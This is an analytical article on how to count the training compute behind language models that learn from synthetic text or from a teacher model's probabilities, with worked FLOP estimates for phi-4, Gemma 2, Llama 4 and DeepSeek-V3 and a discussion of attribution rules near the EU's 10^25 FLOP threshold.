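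The highest reported share is for Composer 1.5, a programming model from the AI coding software company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a company blog post, Cursor disclosed that reinforcement learning took more compute than pre-training the base model. If Cursor was measuring FLOP, counting only pre-training would miss more than half of the total. If it was measuring chip time, reinforcement learning's share of FLOP could be much smaller. Composer 1.5 is weak evidence for Digital Applied's conclusion that post-training now exceeds pre-training at the leading AI companies. Reinforcement learning can overtake pre-training much more easily when the base model is small, and the leading companies spend far more on theirs.

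## An 8-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's text

AlphaGo Zero and R1-Zero generated their own training data, but many language models learn partly from text that a different model wrote. Writing that text can take more compute than training on it. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, notes that NVIDIA used language models to rephrase about 2 trillion tokens of web text for one dataset. People who measure training compute disagree about whether to count the compute used to write the text toward the total for the model trained on it.

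### A hypothetical student

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using each token once. Llama 3.1 405B generated 1 trillion of those tokens, and people wrote the other 14 trillion. Training the student takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion, or 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

The teacher uses 2 FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, so a trillion tokens take 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP if the developer keeps all of them. Developers often generate several versions of a text and keep only the best one. If this developer keeps one token in ten, the teacher has to write 10 trillion tokens, which takes 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

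| | Every token kept | One token in ten kept |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Generation | 8.1 × 10^23 | 8.1 × 10^24 |
| **Training and generation** | **1.5 × 10^24** | **8.8 × 10^24** |
| Total with all of the teacher's own training | 4.0 × 10^25 | 4.7 × 10^25 |

The highest total is 65 times the lowest. Most of that gap comes from the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the teacher, but generating the text alone can raise the total twelvefold.

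For any student and teacher, generation takes 2 × T × U ÷ k FLOP and training takes 6 × S × D, so

generation ÷ training = (T ÷ 3S) × (U ÷ D) ÷ k

where T and S are the active parameters of the teacher and the student, U is the number of synthetic tokens the developer keeps, D is the number of tokens the student trains on, and k is the share of the teacher's output that the developer keeps. In the example, T ÷ 3S is about 17, which means that each token takes 17 times as much compute to write as to train on. Synthetic text makes up only a fifteenth of the training data, so the ratio is 1.1 if the developer keeps everything and 11 if it keeps a tenth.

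U counts each synthetic token once, while D counts it every time the student reads it. A developer who repeats synthetic text can therefore generate less of it for the same amount of training. If the student read 100 billion synthetic tokens ten times each, generating them would take a tenth as much compute as generating one trillion tokens to be read once.

The formula leaves out the compute the teacher uses to process its input. To rephrase a web page, a teacher must first process the page, which also takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. If the original page is as long as the rephrased version, this doubles the compute for generation, to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP in the example where every token is kept.

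An 8-billion-parameter student model may stop benefiting from more synthetic text at about 1 trillion tokens. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, a Microsoft study, found that gains from synthetic mathematical text began to shrink near 300 billion tokens and that a model of this size performed best at 1 trillion.

### Phi-4: a disclosed student and an undisclosed teacher

Microsoft's phi-4 resembles the hypothetical student but has 14 billion parameters and a much larger share of synthetic text in its training data. Its model card, *phi-4*, lists 9.8 trillion training tokens and 1,920 H100 chips running for 21 days. Training on that many tokens takes 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. To do this in 21 days, the chips would have needed to run at about 24 per cent utilisation, which is within the usual range, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

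*Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) doesn't give enough figures to calculate the generation compute. It describes 50 types of synthetic dataset totalling about 400 billion tokens. Its breakdown of the training data lists 290 billion tokens of synthetic text and another 290 billion of rewritten web pages, which it also classes as synthetic, and it doesn't explain why these figures differ from the 400 billion. The student read the synthetic text almost 14 times and the rewritten pages about five times, so the two together made up 55 per cent of the tokens it read but about 18 per cent of the distinct tokens in its training data. Generating new text for every reading would have taken roughly ten times as much compute.

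The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. Epoch AI and Google DeepMind estimate that generating the synthetic text took about 25 per cent as much compute as pre-training phi-4. That would fit a teacher with 180 to 260 billion active parameters if Microsoft kept all the text it generated, or 60 to 90 billion if Microsoft kept a third.

Microsoft discarded some of the generated text. To select questions, Abdin and colleagues had a model answer each one several times, then dropped the questions on which all the answers agreed (too easy) or none did (too hard or unclear). For other datasets, a model wrote a response, criticised it and wrote an improved version. If all three texts are equally long and only the last goes into the dataset, the developer keeps a third of the output, even without a filter. The report's description of these methods doesn't give the share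 of output kept or the compute used.

One of phi-4's post-training methods discards far more. Abdin and colleagues looked for single tokens that determine whether a solution succeeds, such as a word that commits the model to a particular way of solving an equation. To find them, they cut a solution off at some point, had the model complete it many times and checked how often the answer was right. In an illustration with GPT-4o, they used 529 completions for each token of one solution. The resulting training example contrasts one good token with one bad one, so the method discards almost all the text the model wrote to find them.

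### Cosmopedia and FinePhrase: published chip-hours

Open datasets are better documented. Hugging Face's Cosmopedia contains 25 billion tokens of textbooks, blog posts and stories, all written by Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 13 billion active parameters. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) report in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* that generating it took more than 10,000 H100 hours. They compare Cosmopedia with REWIRE, a dataset of web pages rewritten by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and with their own dataset, FinePhrase. For FinePhrase, the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 turned web pages into tables, tutorials, mathematics problems and question-and-answer lists.

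The compute for generating each dataset is 2 FLOP per active parameter for every token. Dividing that by the compute the chips could have performed at full speed in the same time gives their utilisation.

| Dataset | Tokens | FLOP for writing | H100 hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmopedia | 25 billion | 6.5 × 10^20 | More than 10,000 | Under 2% |
| REWIRE | 400 billion | 5.6 × 10^22 | About 352,000 | 4.5% |
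| FinePhrase | 486 billion | 1.7 × 10^21 | About 14,700 | 3.2% |

The true utilisation was somewhat higher, because these totals exclude the source pages the models read and any text the developers discarded. FinePhrase's software also guessed several tokens ahead and checked them together, so the chips did some work on wrong guesses. Even so, the figures are close to the 1 to 3 per cent calculated for R1-Zero.

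If a 405-billion-parameter teacher generated text as efficiently for its size as REWIRE's model, a trillion tokens would take about 5 million H100 hours, while training the student at 40 per cent utilisation would take about half a million. The two jobs require similar numbers of FLOP, but generation needs ten times as much chip time. If the developer kept only one token in ten, generation would take about 51 million hours, well above the 31 million that Meta used to train the teacher. Few developers would do that for an 8-billion-parameter student, so the one-in-ten case is best read as an upper limit for pre-training data. Keeping so little is more realistic for small fine-tuning sets, where Meta kept one answer out of 10 to 30.

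Niklaus and colleagues also trained student models of 0.5 to 6.2 billion parameters on the rephrased text. Each student trained on about 21 billion tokens, usually half rephrased and half original. Training a 1.2-billion-parameter student took about 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP. Generating the rephrased half would add 24 per cent to that with SmolLM2 and 375 per cent with Gemma 3 27B, the largest generator they tested.

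Of these developers, Niklaus and colleagues disclosed the most: the generator, the prompts, the dataset, the chip-hours and the students' training settings. Cosmopedia's documentation, in a copy on Ecosyste.ms, gives the generation time and describes how its makers removed duplicates and text that overlapped with tests. Microsoft described phi-4's training in detail but did not disclose the compute used for its data.

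Discarded work can also include whole datasets. Hugging Face says the search for FinePhrase's recipe took 90 experiments and 12.7 GPU-years. That is about 111,000 chip-hours, more than seven times what it took to generate the final dataset. Most of this is better classed as experiment compute, since its purpose was to choose a method. But if a developer later adds a trial dataset to the training mix, the compute used to generate it would move into the generation total.

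### The case for counting generation

Generated text can make a student more capable without increasing its own training compute. Niklaus and colleagues' 1.2-billion-parameter student averaged 13.8 points across 12 tests when trained on DCLM, the best existing dataset they tried, and 17.2 when trained on equal parts of web text and FinePhrase's tables. Counting only the student's training compute gives both versions the same total, although the second also benefited from the computation used to generate the tables.

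Phi-4's developers saw a similar effect, except on factual knowledge. They trained an experimental 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone and compared it with phi-3-medium, an earlier model of about the same size whose training data also included web pages. The new model scored 12 points higher on a programming test and 5 points higher on a mathematics test, but 15 points lower on a test of factual knowledge. Phi-4 itself, trained on a mixture of synthetic and other text, outscored its teacher on graduate-level science questions by 56 per cent to 51. The teacher's text clearly contributed to phi-4's ability, though post-training also helped.

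Excluding the compute used to generate data also gives developers an incentive to shift computation from training to data generation. Hugging Face cites a study of more than 1,000 models in which replacing about 30 per cent of the web text with rephrased text made pre-training five to ten times faster. *BeyondWeb* (2025), a paper on a commercial dataset of rephrased text, reports training up to 7.7 times faster than with open web data.

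If the five- to tenfold gain applied to the 8-billion-parameter student, training it on 30 per cent synthetic text would take 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to match a result that would otherwise take between 3.6 × 10^24 and 7.2 × 10^24. Generating that text with the 405-billion-parameter teacher would take another 3.6 × 10^24, for a total of 4.4 × 10^24. The reported compute would fall by 80 to 90 per cent, mostly because it leaves out generation. The compute actually used would be between 21 per cent higher and 39 per cent lower.

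With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher, generating the text would add only 2 per cent to the student's training compute, so nearly all of the saving would remain after counting generation. The incentive to shift compute into data generation therefore matters most when the teacher is much larger than the student.

Counting the compute used to generate training text could also matter for regulation. A 70-billion-parameter student trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If its developer also used the 405-billion-parameter teacher to generate 10 trillion tokens and kept a tenth of them, including generation would bring the total to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

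### The case against

Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic text because it works like text written by people, and nobody counts the production of human text toward a model's compute. In the example, 1 trillion synthetic tokens more than double the total, while the 14 trillion human tokens add only the compute used to train the student on them. If people had written the other trillion too, the student might be just as capable, but its total would be less than half as large.

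This is a good reason not to treat the total as a measure of how much the student learned, but a weaker reason to leave generation out of a compute count. A developer can get another trillion tokens from a teacher model by buying more chips, which wouldn't work with human writers. The supply of synthetic text therefore depends on compute, which the count is supposed to measure.

The line between human and synthetic text is also less clear than the objection suggests. Niklaus and colleagues chose their web pages with a classifier trained on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's ratings of educational quality, and phi-4's web filters were trained on about a million judgements by language models, so both used some model output to select the human text. This probably took little compute, since the large models rated only a sample and much smaller classifiers did the rest.

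A more serious objection is that generation compute is a poor measure of how useful the text is. In Niklaus and colleagues' tests, using a generator with more than about 1 billion parameters usually didn't improve the text for training. Their 6.2-billion-parameter student scored 16.9 with text from a 1-billion-parameter generator and 16.7 with text from a generator 27 times as large. *BeyondWeb* found that a 3-billion-parameter model trained on its data outperformed an 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of Cosmopedia tokens, so the choice of text more than made up for the larger model's extra training compute.

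If the hypothetical developer replaced its teacher with SmolLM2, generation would take 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP instead of 8.1 × 10^23, a reduction by a factor of about 240, possibly with no loss of quality. Quality may hold up only for rephrasing, where the source page already contains the facts. Even then, for one complicated prompt that asked the generator to plan before rewriting, a 4-billion-parameter model did better than a 1-billion-parameter one. Generating new solutions to hard problems probably requires a still stronger teacher, because the teacher has to be able to solve them.

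Training compute has a similar weakness, because two developers can use the same amount and get very different models. But scaling laws that hold across many models relate training compute to performance. Nobody has shown a comparable relationship between the compute used to generate a dataset and the ability of the student models trained on it.

Rejection rates make the count less predictable. The student trains on a trillion synthetic tokens in both columns of the table, but generating them takes ten times as much compute if the developer keeps only one token in ten. The total is then 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10^25. A slightly stricter filter, keeping less than about 8.7 per cent, would push the total over the threshold and could change the model's legal status.

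Discarded text should count if generating it helped the developer get better training text. When a teacher model generates ten solutions and a program keeps the only correct one, the count should include all ten, because generating several and selecting among them gave the developer a better solution than the teacher's average output. Text that the developer generated but never used for training or selection did not help the student model, so it should not count.

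Some filtering may not improve the student model. Niklaus and colleagues compared mathematics problems written by SmolLM2 and by Qwen 3, a model of the same size. Solutions were complete in 68 per cent of SmolLM2's outputs and 100 per cent of Qwen's, yet student models trained on SmolLM2's text, which was more varied, performed better. Discarding the outputs with incomplete solutions would have raised the compute per kept problem by almost half, and there is no evidence that it would have produced a better student.

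*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry statement in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the EU not to require developers to track the compute used to generate synthetic data. It argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix, and that isolating the compute for the part they do use is technically infeasible. The claim of infeasibility seems too strong for text a developer generates itself. If a developer used a known amount of compute to generate 2 trillion tokens and put half of them into the mix, it can assign half of the compute to the student model. This is an average, since some tokens take more attempts than others, but it requires only a record of the job and a token count. The claim is more convincing for old datasets whose makers kept no records.

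Outsiders have much less information. Erben and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text and which model wrote it. Someone who obtained all 15 trillion tokens of the student's training data would first have to find the trillion synthetic tokens, then work out whether a model with 1.7 billion or 405 billion parameters wrote them. Official summaries may be too vague to help. Microsoft's (2025) data summary for phi-4 gives the amount of training text only as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens.

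This makes it hard to enforce a rule that counts the compute used to generate training text, but that compute is still relevant to the total. A developer that ran the teacher on its own chips can report generation compute as easily as it reports the compute for its training run. The rule would be hardest to enforce on developers that have a reason to hide their teacher.

The strongest of these objections to a single combined total is that the compute used to generate data is only weakly related to the data's usefulness. This is a reason to report generation compute on a separate line, with the teacher's size and the number of tokens generated and kept. Readers could then see whether the 8-billion-parameter student's data came from a small model rephrasing web pages or a large one solving problems.

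### Text that a developer buys, downloads or shares

A developer that pays to use a closed model over the internet, through an API, can't count the chips that ran it but knows how many tokens it paid for, including those it discarded. It doesn't know how many active parameters the teacher has. If it knew only that the teacher had between 50 and 500 billion, it would estimate that generating a trillion tokens took between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, or 14 to 139 per cent of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter student.

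The seller could disclose its FLOP per token, but halving that figure would give roughly the model's number of active parameters, which most companies keep secret. A regulator could receive the figure in confidence or set a standard one for each class of model. If it did neither, leaving out the compute used to generate purchased text would favour developers who buy from an API over those who run an open teacher themselves, even if the two students trained on identical text.

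The compute used to generate a public dataset can be easier to count. FinePhrase's makers, for example, have published what it took to generate theirs. If the 8-billion-parameter student trained once on all 486 billion tokens, generating them would add 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2 per cent of the student's training compute. That amount belongs in a count of the compute that produced the student's capability, but not in a count of what its developer used or what a rival would need, because FinePhrase is free to download.

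An exemption for public data would be easy to exploit if it covered the company that made the data. The hypothetical developer could generate the trillion tokens with its 405-billion-parameter teacher, publish them and then train on them, which would remove between 8.1 × 10^23 and 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP from its total. A rule could prevent this by exempting other users of the dataset but not its maker.

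Companies also reuse their own data. Microsoft trained phi-1.5 on the 7 billion tokens it had used for phi-1, about a billion of them synthetic, plus roughly 20 billion new synthetic tokens, according to *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023). Microsoft describes phi-4's training data as an extension of phi-3's.

Suppose ten students like the one in the example each train on the same trillion tokens, all of which the developer kept. Counting the full 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP of generation toward each student gives it the same total as if it were the only one trained on that text. This suits a regulator asking what went into a particular model, because a student doesn't become less capable when others train on the same text. But adding up the ten totals would count 8.1 × 10^24 FLOP of generation, ten times what the teacher used, so the method would overstate how much compute a company or the whole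 industry used.

Dividing the generation compute equally among the students would avoid counting it more than once. Each student would be assigned 8.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about 11 per cent of its own training compute. But the first student would start with the full amount, and its total would fall each time the developer trained another. A company near a legal threshold could then lower a model's reported compute by training nine more students on the same data. Assigning all the generation compute to the first student would keep the totals fixed, but a company could train a small model first so that its larger successors were assigned none.

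## Gemma, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3: attributing the cost of a teacher model

When a student model learns from text that a teacher generated, the teacher runs only on the text it generates. A student can also learn from the probabilities a teacher assigns to each possible next token, which requires the teacher to process every token the student trains on. A 405-billion-parameter teacher would need about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to process the 8-billion-parameter student's 15 trillion training tokens, 17 times as much as the student's own training. Training the teacher took another 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and researchers disagree about how much of that to count toward the student's training compute.

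### Learning from probabilities

In ordinary pre-training, the training program scores the student on the probability it gave to a single token, the one that really came next. If the text reads "The museum is closed on Mondays", only the probability of "Mondays" matters. A teacher might give 60 per cent to "Mondays", 15 per cent to "Sundays" and the rest to other days and to words such as "public". Distillation trains the student to match that whole list. The program minimises

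−Σ P_T(x) × log P_S(x)

where P_T(x) and P_S(x) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token x, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google DeepMind's technical report on a family of open models, gives this formula and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens.

The teacher uses 17 times as much compute per token as the student, the same ratio as when it generates text. But the generated text made up only a fifteenth of the student's data, while here the ratio applies to all the student's data.

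Chip time rises proportionally less than the FLOP count because the teacher doesn't generate any text. At 40 per cent utilisation, running it over all 15 trillion tokens would take about 8.5 million H100 hours, compared with about 5 million to generate one trillion.

Erben and colleagues propose a rule that counts these forward passes but not the generation of reusable text. Under that rule, the student's total would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold. If the same teacher instead generated a trillion tokens of reusable text for the student, the total would stay at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

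In a variant called on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for it. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) explains that the teacher can then guide the student on the passages it produces, including its mistakes. Google DeepMind used this method in Gemma 2's post-training. Generating the text adds 2 FLOP per student parameter for each token, which raises the compute per token by 17 per cent for a 9-billion-parameter student and a 27-billion-parameter teacher. Chip time increases by more, because models generate text slowly. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) cites the extra compute as one reason for using fixed text instead.

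### Storing the teacher's probabilities

If the text is fixed, a developer can run the teacher once, save its probabilities and use them for several students. Saving all of them is impractical. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so at two bytes per probability, saving them for 15 trillion positions would take almost 4 million terabytes. *Let the Data Decide* (2026) describes the usual remedy of keeping only the teacher's highest-scoring tokens at each position. Keeping 50, at six bytes each, would take about 4,500 terabytes.

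*FastDraft* (2024), a method for training small models to predict a larger model's next tokens, did this and cut fine-tuning time by a factor of six to nine, with no noticeable loss of quality. Counting only the final training job would record that saving as a fall in compute, even though the teacher had already done part of the computation.

Developers can also run the teacher alongside the student. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system, also used for DeepSeek-V4, in which the teacher sends the inputs to its final layer for each token and the student's chips run a copy of that layer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the teacher would send 16,384 numbers per token instead of 128,000. The final layer accounts for about half a per cent of the compute in the teacher's forward pass, so a log of the student's chips would omit nearly all of the teacher's compute.

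Erben and colleagues count a teacher's probabilities because, they argue, other training projects can't easily reuse them. But this can conflict with their test of whether a computation depends on the model's current state. A teacher's probabilities for a fixed text don't depend on the student, so the test, applied strictly, would include on-policy distillation and exclude ordinary distillation. A developer could then remove 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the student's total by saving the teacher's outputs before training. Their annex lists distillation as an open accounting problem. Counting the teacher's forward passes in both cases would be more consistent.

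### Gemma 2 and Llama 4: teachers inside one company

Google DeepMind trained Gemma 2's largest model, with 27 billion parameters, on 13 trillion tokens without a teacher. The two smaller models learned to match a teacher's probabilities for each next token, the 9-billion-parameter model on 8 trillion tokens and the 2-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion. *Gemma 2* describes the teacher only as "a large language model", but a passage on its experiments mentions a "target distillation from 27B to 9B". The table assumes that the 27-billion-parameter model taught both smaller models, and it uses the exact parameter counts from *Gemma 2*.

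| Model | Own training | Teacher's forward passes | Total with all of the teacher's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.1 × 10^24 | None | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.4 × 10^23 | 4.4 × 10^23 | 3.0 × 10^24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.1 × 10^22 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^24 |

Including the teacher's forward passes doubles the total for the 9B model and more than quadruples it for the 2B model. Adding the teacher's training makes the 2B model's total 72 times its own training compute. The three totals in the last column include the 27B model's training three times, so they add up to 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP, although the whole family took only 3.1 × 10^24.

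Outsiders can't check these estimates against chip time. The report gives the type and number of chips for each model, but not how long they ran or which ones ran the teacher. Its estimate of carbon emissions covers the pre-training of all the models together.

In the report's experiments, a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens averaged 60.3 across three tests when it learned from the text alone and 67.7 when it learned from a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The student's training compute was the same both times, but the teacher's forward passes roughly doubled the total. Ordinary training with twice the compute might have closed some of the gap, but probably not all of it, because small models gain little from longer training, according to the report.

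In another experiment, a distilled model with 400 million parameters predicted text as well as an ordinary one with 1 billion. If both trained on the same number of tokens, the smaller model's own training took 40 per cent as much compute as the larger one's. Including the 7-billion-parameter teacher's forward passes raises the total to 2.7 times the larger model's compute. Distillation saved compute here only if the teacher's probabilities were already available.

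When Meta announced Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that Maverick, a model with 17 billion active parameters, had learned from Behemoth, a teacher with 288 billion. Meta trained the two together. Behemoth's own training already required a forward pass over most of the text used to train Maverick, so Meta reused the probabilities from those passes. It ran Behemoth separately only on text added for Maverick's training, and it didn't say how much text that was.

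Training Maverick on about 22 trillion tokens took 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Running Behemoth separately over all of those tokens would have taken another 1.3 × 10^25. Maverick's total is above the EU threshold if it includes every Behemoth pass that supplied probabilities, but well below it if it includes only the extra passes Meta had to run, assuming there were few. More precise measurement wouldn't settle which total is right, because the passes served both models at once.

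### When distillation beats ordinary training

Whether distillation saves compute depends on how much of the teacher's compute is included. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Distillation Scaling Laws* with teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, trained on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students learned only from the teachers' probabilities.

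The researchers, most of them at Apple, ran three sets of experiments. In the first, they trained six teachers of 198 million to 7.75 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and distilled each one into students of many sizes at four fixed compute budgets. In the second, they kept four students fixed and varied the teachers' size and training length. In the third, they combined ten teachers with students of five sizes, each trained for several different lengths.

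The researchers fitted a formula to the results that estimates how well a student will predict text, with an error of about 1 per cent or less. Its only inputs are the student's size, the number of tokens it trains on and the teacher's own prediction error. A small teacher trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly are therefore interchangeable if they predict text equally well. The formula also accounts for the capacity gap: improving the teacher beyond a certain point makes the student worse, because the student can no longer imitate it.

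Their equation for the compute has two switches:

C ≈ 3 × F(S) × D_S + F(T) × (a × D_S + b × 3 × D_T)

F is the forward-pass compute per token, about 2 FLOP per parameter, although Busbridge and colleagues use a more exact expression that includes attention. D_S and D_T are the numbers of tokens used to train the student and the teacher. Setting a to 1 includes the teacher's forward passes for the student, and setting b to 1 includes the teacher's training. Either can also take a value between 0 and 1, so b = 0.1 would count a tenth of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total.

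The table applies the equation to the 8-billion-parameter student, using 2 FLOP per parameter, and gives the study's general finding for each setting.

| Teacher compute included | a | b | Total for the example | Which method gives the better student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 7.2 × 10^23 | Distillation, up to a limit |
| Forward passes | 1 | 0 | 1.3 × 10^25 | Distillation, up to a limit |
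| Training | 0 | 1 | 3.9 × 10^25 | Ordinary training |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 5.1 × 10^25 | Ordinary training |

If the compute count excludes the teacher's training, distillation produces a better student than ordinary training with the same compute, but only up to a level of compute that rises with the student's size. Above that level, ordinary training catches up, because with enough text a student can learn everything its size allows without a teacher. If the count includes the teacher's forward passes, the developer also has to weigh the benefit of a better teacher against the compute needed to run it.

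When the teacher's training compute is counted and the developer wants only one student, ordinary training always produces a better model than distillation for the same total compute. Busbridge and colleagues say this was to be expected, because otherwise a developer could improve on ordinary training by using part of the same compute to train a second model. Distillation can still be worthwhile for a developer that uses the teacher for several students or sells access to it.

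The best teacher size also depends on which compute is counted. When a developer's compute budget has to cover both the teacher's training and its forward passes, the ideal teacher grows with the budget until it is slightly larger than the student and then stops growing. A teacher 50 times the student's size, as in the example, makes sense only if someone else supplied most of the teacher's compute or the count excludes the teacher.

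These results help express a teacher's contribution in FLOP, a problem that Erben and colleagues considered intractable. One could ask how much compute a student of the same size would need to predict text equally well with ordinary training. Where distillation helps, the answer must lie between the student's own compute, which understates its capability, and the total including all of the teacher's compute, which overstates it because ordinary training with that much would give a better model.

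The range for the example is therefore 7.2 × 10^23 to 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too wide to be much use on its own. The formula could narrow it, but 15 trillion tokens is about 30 times the most that Busbridge and colleagues tested, and with that much text the student may no longer benefit from a teacher. Google DeepMind's comparison stopped at 500 billion tokens, so it doesn't settle this either. Busbridge and colleagues also measured only how well models predict web text, so their results can't be used to estimate how much a student gains by learning to reason from a teacher's worked solutions.

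### DeepSeek-V3 and R1: a shared base model

DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models seem to have contributed to each other's training. V3 learned to reason partly from text generated by an R1 model, and DeepSeek built the released R1 on V3's base model. If V3's training compute included all of R1's and R1's included all of V3's, the calculation would never end.

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the teacher as "one of the DeepSeek R1 series models" without giving a version. The teacher is unlikely to have been the R1 that DeepSeek released in January 2025, because V3 came out the month before. It was more likely an earlier internal version, but the description doesn't identify that version's base model.

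Counting training runs instead of model names removes the loop, since a run can only use the results of earlier ones. DeepSeek first trained V3's base model. An R1-type model then wrote examples, and DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on them to make the released V3. Separately, it trained R1-Zero and the released R1 from the same base. A model's total is the compute of every run that contributed to it, directly or through another model, with each run counted once. Erben and colleagues propose the same for merged models, counting a shared base once and adding the separate training of each version.

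Training DeepSeek-V3's base model took 2.783 million H800 chip-hours, including the stage that lengthened its context, and V3's post-training took another 5,000. Training R1 from the same base took 147,000 more, including the hours for R1-Zero, so R1's total is 2.93 million. Adding that to V3's total of 2.788 million would give 5.72 million hours but count the base model twice.

The correct total for V3 depends on the unnamed teacher:

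- If DeepSeek built the teacher on V3's base and its further training took as long as the released R1's, V3's total rises by 147,000 hours to 2.94 million, an increase of 5 per cent.
- If DeepSeek built it on an older base model, that model's pre-training counts too. An older base that took a third as long to pre-train as V3's would bring V3's total to about 3.8 million hours, an increase of 37 per cent.

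Both figures leave out the time the teacher spent writing examples, for which DeepSeek's published costs have no separate entry.

Casper and colleagues use V3 as their main example of the distillation loophole. They argue that leaving out R1's training made the project look far cheaper than it was. DeepSeek did leave it out, but its later figures for R1 suggest that the omitted amount was small unless the teacher had a different base model. The 8-billion-parameter student is a better example, because training its teacher took about 50 times as much compute as training the student.

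### Four ways to charge for a teacher

When one company owns a teacher and uses it for several students, the two simplest rules count either none or all of the teacher's compute toward each student. A third rule divides the teacher's training compute among the students, and a fourth counts only the extra compute each student required. The table applies all four rules to the 8-billion-parameter student, first as the teacher's only student and then as one of ten. It assumes that the teacher runs separately for each student.

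| Rule | Only student | Each of ten students |
|---|---|---|
| Charge nothing | 7.2 × 10^23 | 7.2 × 10^23 |
| Charge everything | 5.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^25 |
| Divide the teacher's training | 5.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Charge only the extra compute | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

If none of the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total, the calculation requires no records of the teacher, but developers can use distillation to lower that total and have an incentive to move as much work as possible into the teacher.

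Counting all of the teacher's compute toward the student removes that incentive but creates others. A student with 1 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens with the same teacher, would total 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the EU threshold, although its own training took only 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP. Its developer could avoid this by training it without a teacher, which might waste compute, or by using a teacher that the rule exempts. The total would also rise with the teacher's training compute even where the capacity gap means a better teacher produces a worse student.

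Dividing the teacher's training compute among its students gives totals that add up to the compute the company used, as long as the teacher isn't also listed separately. But as with shared synthetic data, a developer can lower each student's share by training more students, even tiny ones. Training nine models with 100 million parameters, each on 2 billion tokens with the teacher's saved probabilities, would take about 10^19 FLOP altogether and remove 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP from the real student's total. If the compute were instead divided by use, such as the number of tokens the teacher processes for each purpose, these tiny models would barely reduce the real student's share. However, students of a popular commercial model would also get a very small share, because most of the model's use would be for paying customers.

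Assigning only the extra compute to the student also ensures that all compute is counted once, provided the teacher has its own entry. This method suits a teacher that the company would have trained anyway, and it is close to the recommendation by Erben and colleagues to count a frozen teacher's forward passes but not its training. But it is hard to determine what the company would have done anyway. A company that trained a model mainly to be a teacher could claim it had other plans for it, and outsiders would struggle to disprove this. Joint training, as with Behemoth and Maverick, can bring the extra compute close to zero while the student still benefits from the teacher.

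Under this rule, when the teacher's probabilities are saved and reused, a student's compute total depends on the order of training. If ten students trained on the same text, the first would count 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the other nine 7.2 × 10^23 each, though all ten learned from the same teacher in the same way. Dividing both the forward passes and the teacher's training equally among the students would give each a total of 5.7 × 10^24, below the EU threshold.

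A regulator could require an entry for every teacher, released or not, and a link to it from each student's entry. The choice of attribution rule would then matter less, because anyone could see that a small student had a teacher trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

### Teachers that belong to another company

Any developer can download Llama 3.1 405B, run it on their own text and measure the compute used in the forward passes as easily as Meta could. Casper and colleagues would exempt the compute used to train open models that a developer gets for free. Under that exemption, if Meta and a rival trained identical student models, Meta's total would be 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP and the rival's would be 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

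Closed models are harder to account for. As *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* notes, many companies don't provide their models' token probabilities through an API, so customers usually have to train on the generated text. Casper and colleagues would accept an estimate of the compute behind a closed model based on what is known about the model and the market price of compute. This could work for the forward passes, but you can't infer much about the model's training compute from a price per token.

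Developers that use a closed model without permission also have a reason to hide it. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had trained on its models' outputs, and Anthropic later accused MiniMax over 13 million exchanges with Claude. If those exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens and Claude has between 100 and 500 billion active parameters (both guesses), generating them took between 5 × 10^21 and 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, which is at most 4 per cent of the compute used to train the 8-billion-parameter student.

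Almost all of the compute in dispute is therefore the teacher's training, which only Anthropic can report. Anthropic can also count the exchanges, but only MiniMax knows which of them it used and for which models. To work out a total under any rule that counts the teacher's compute, a regulator would need records from both companies, which are competitors in different countries.

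## DeepSeek-V3's published cost and OpenAI's 2024 budget: experiments and failed runs

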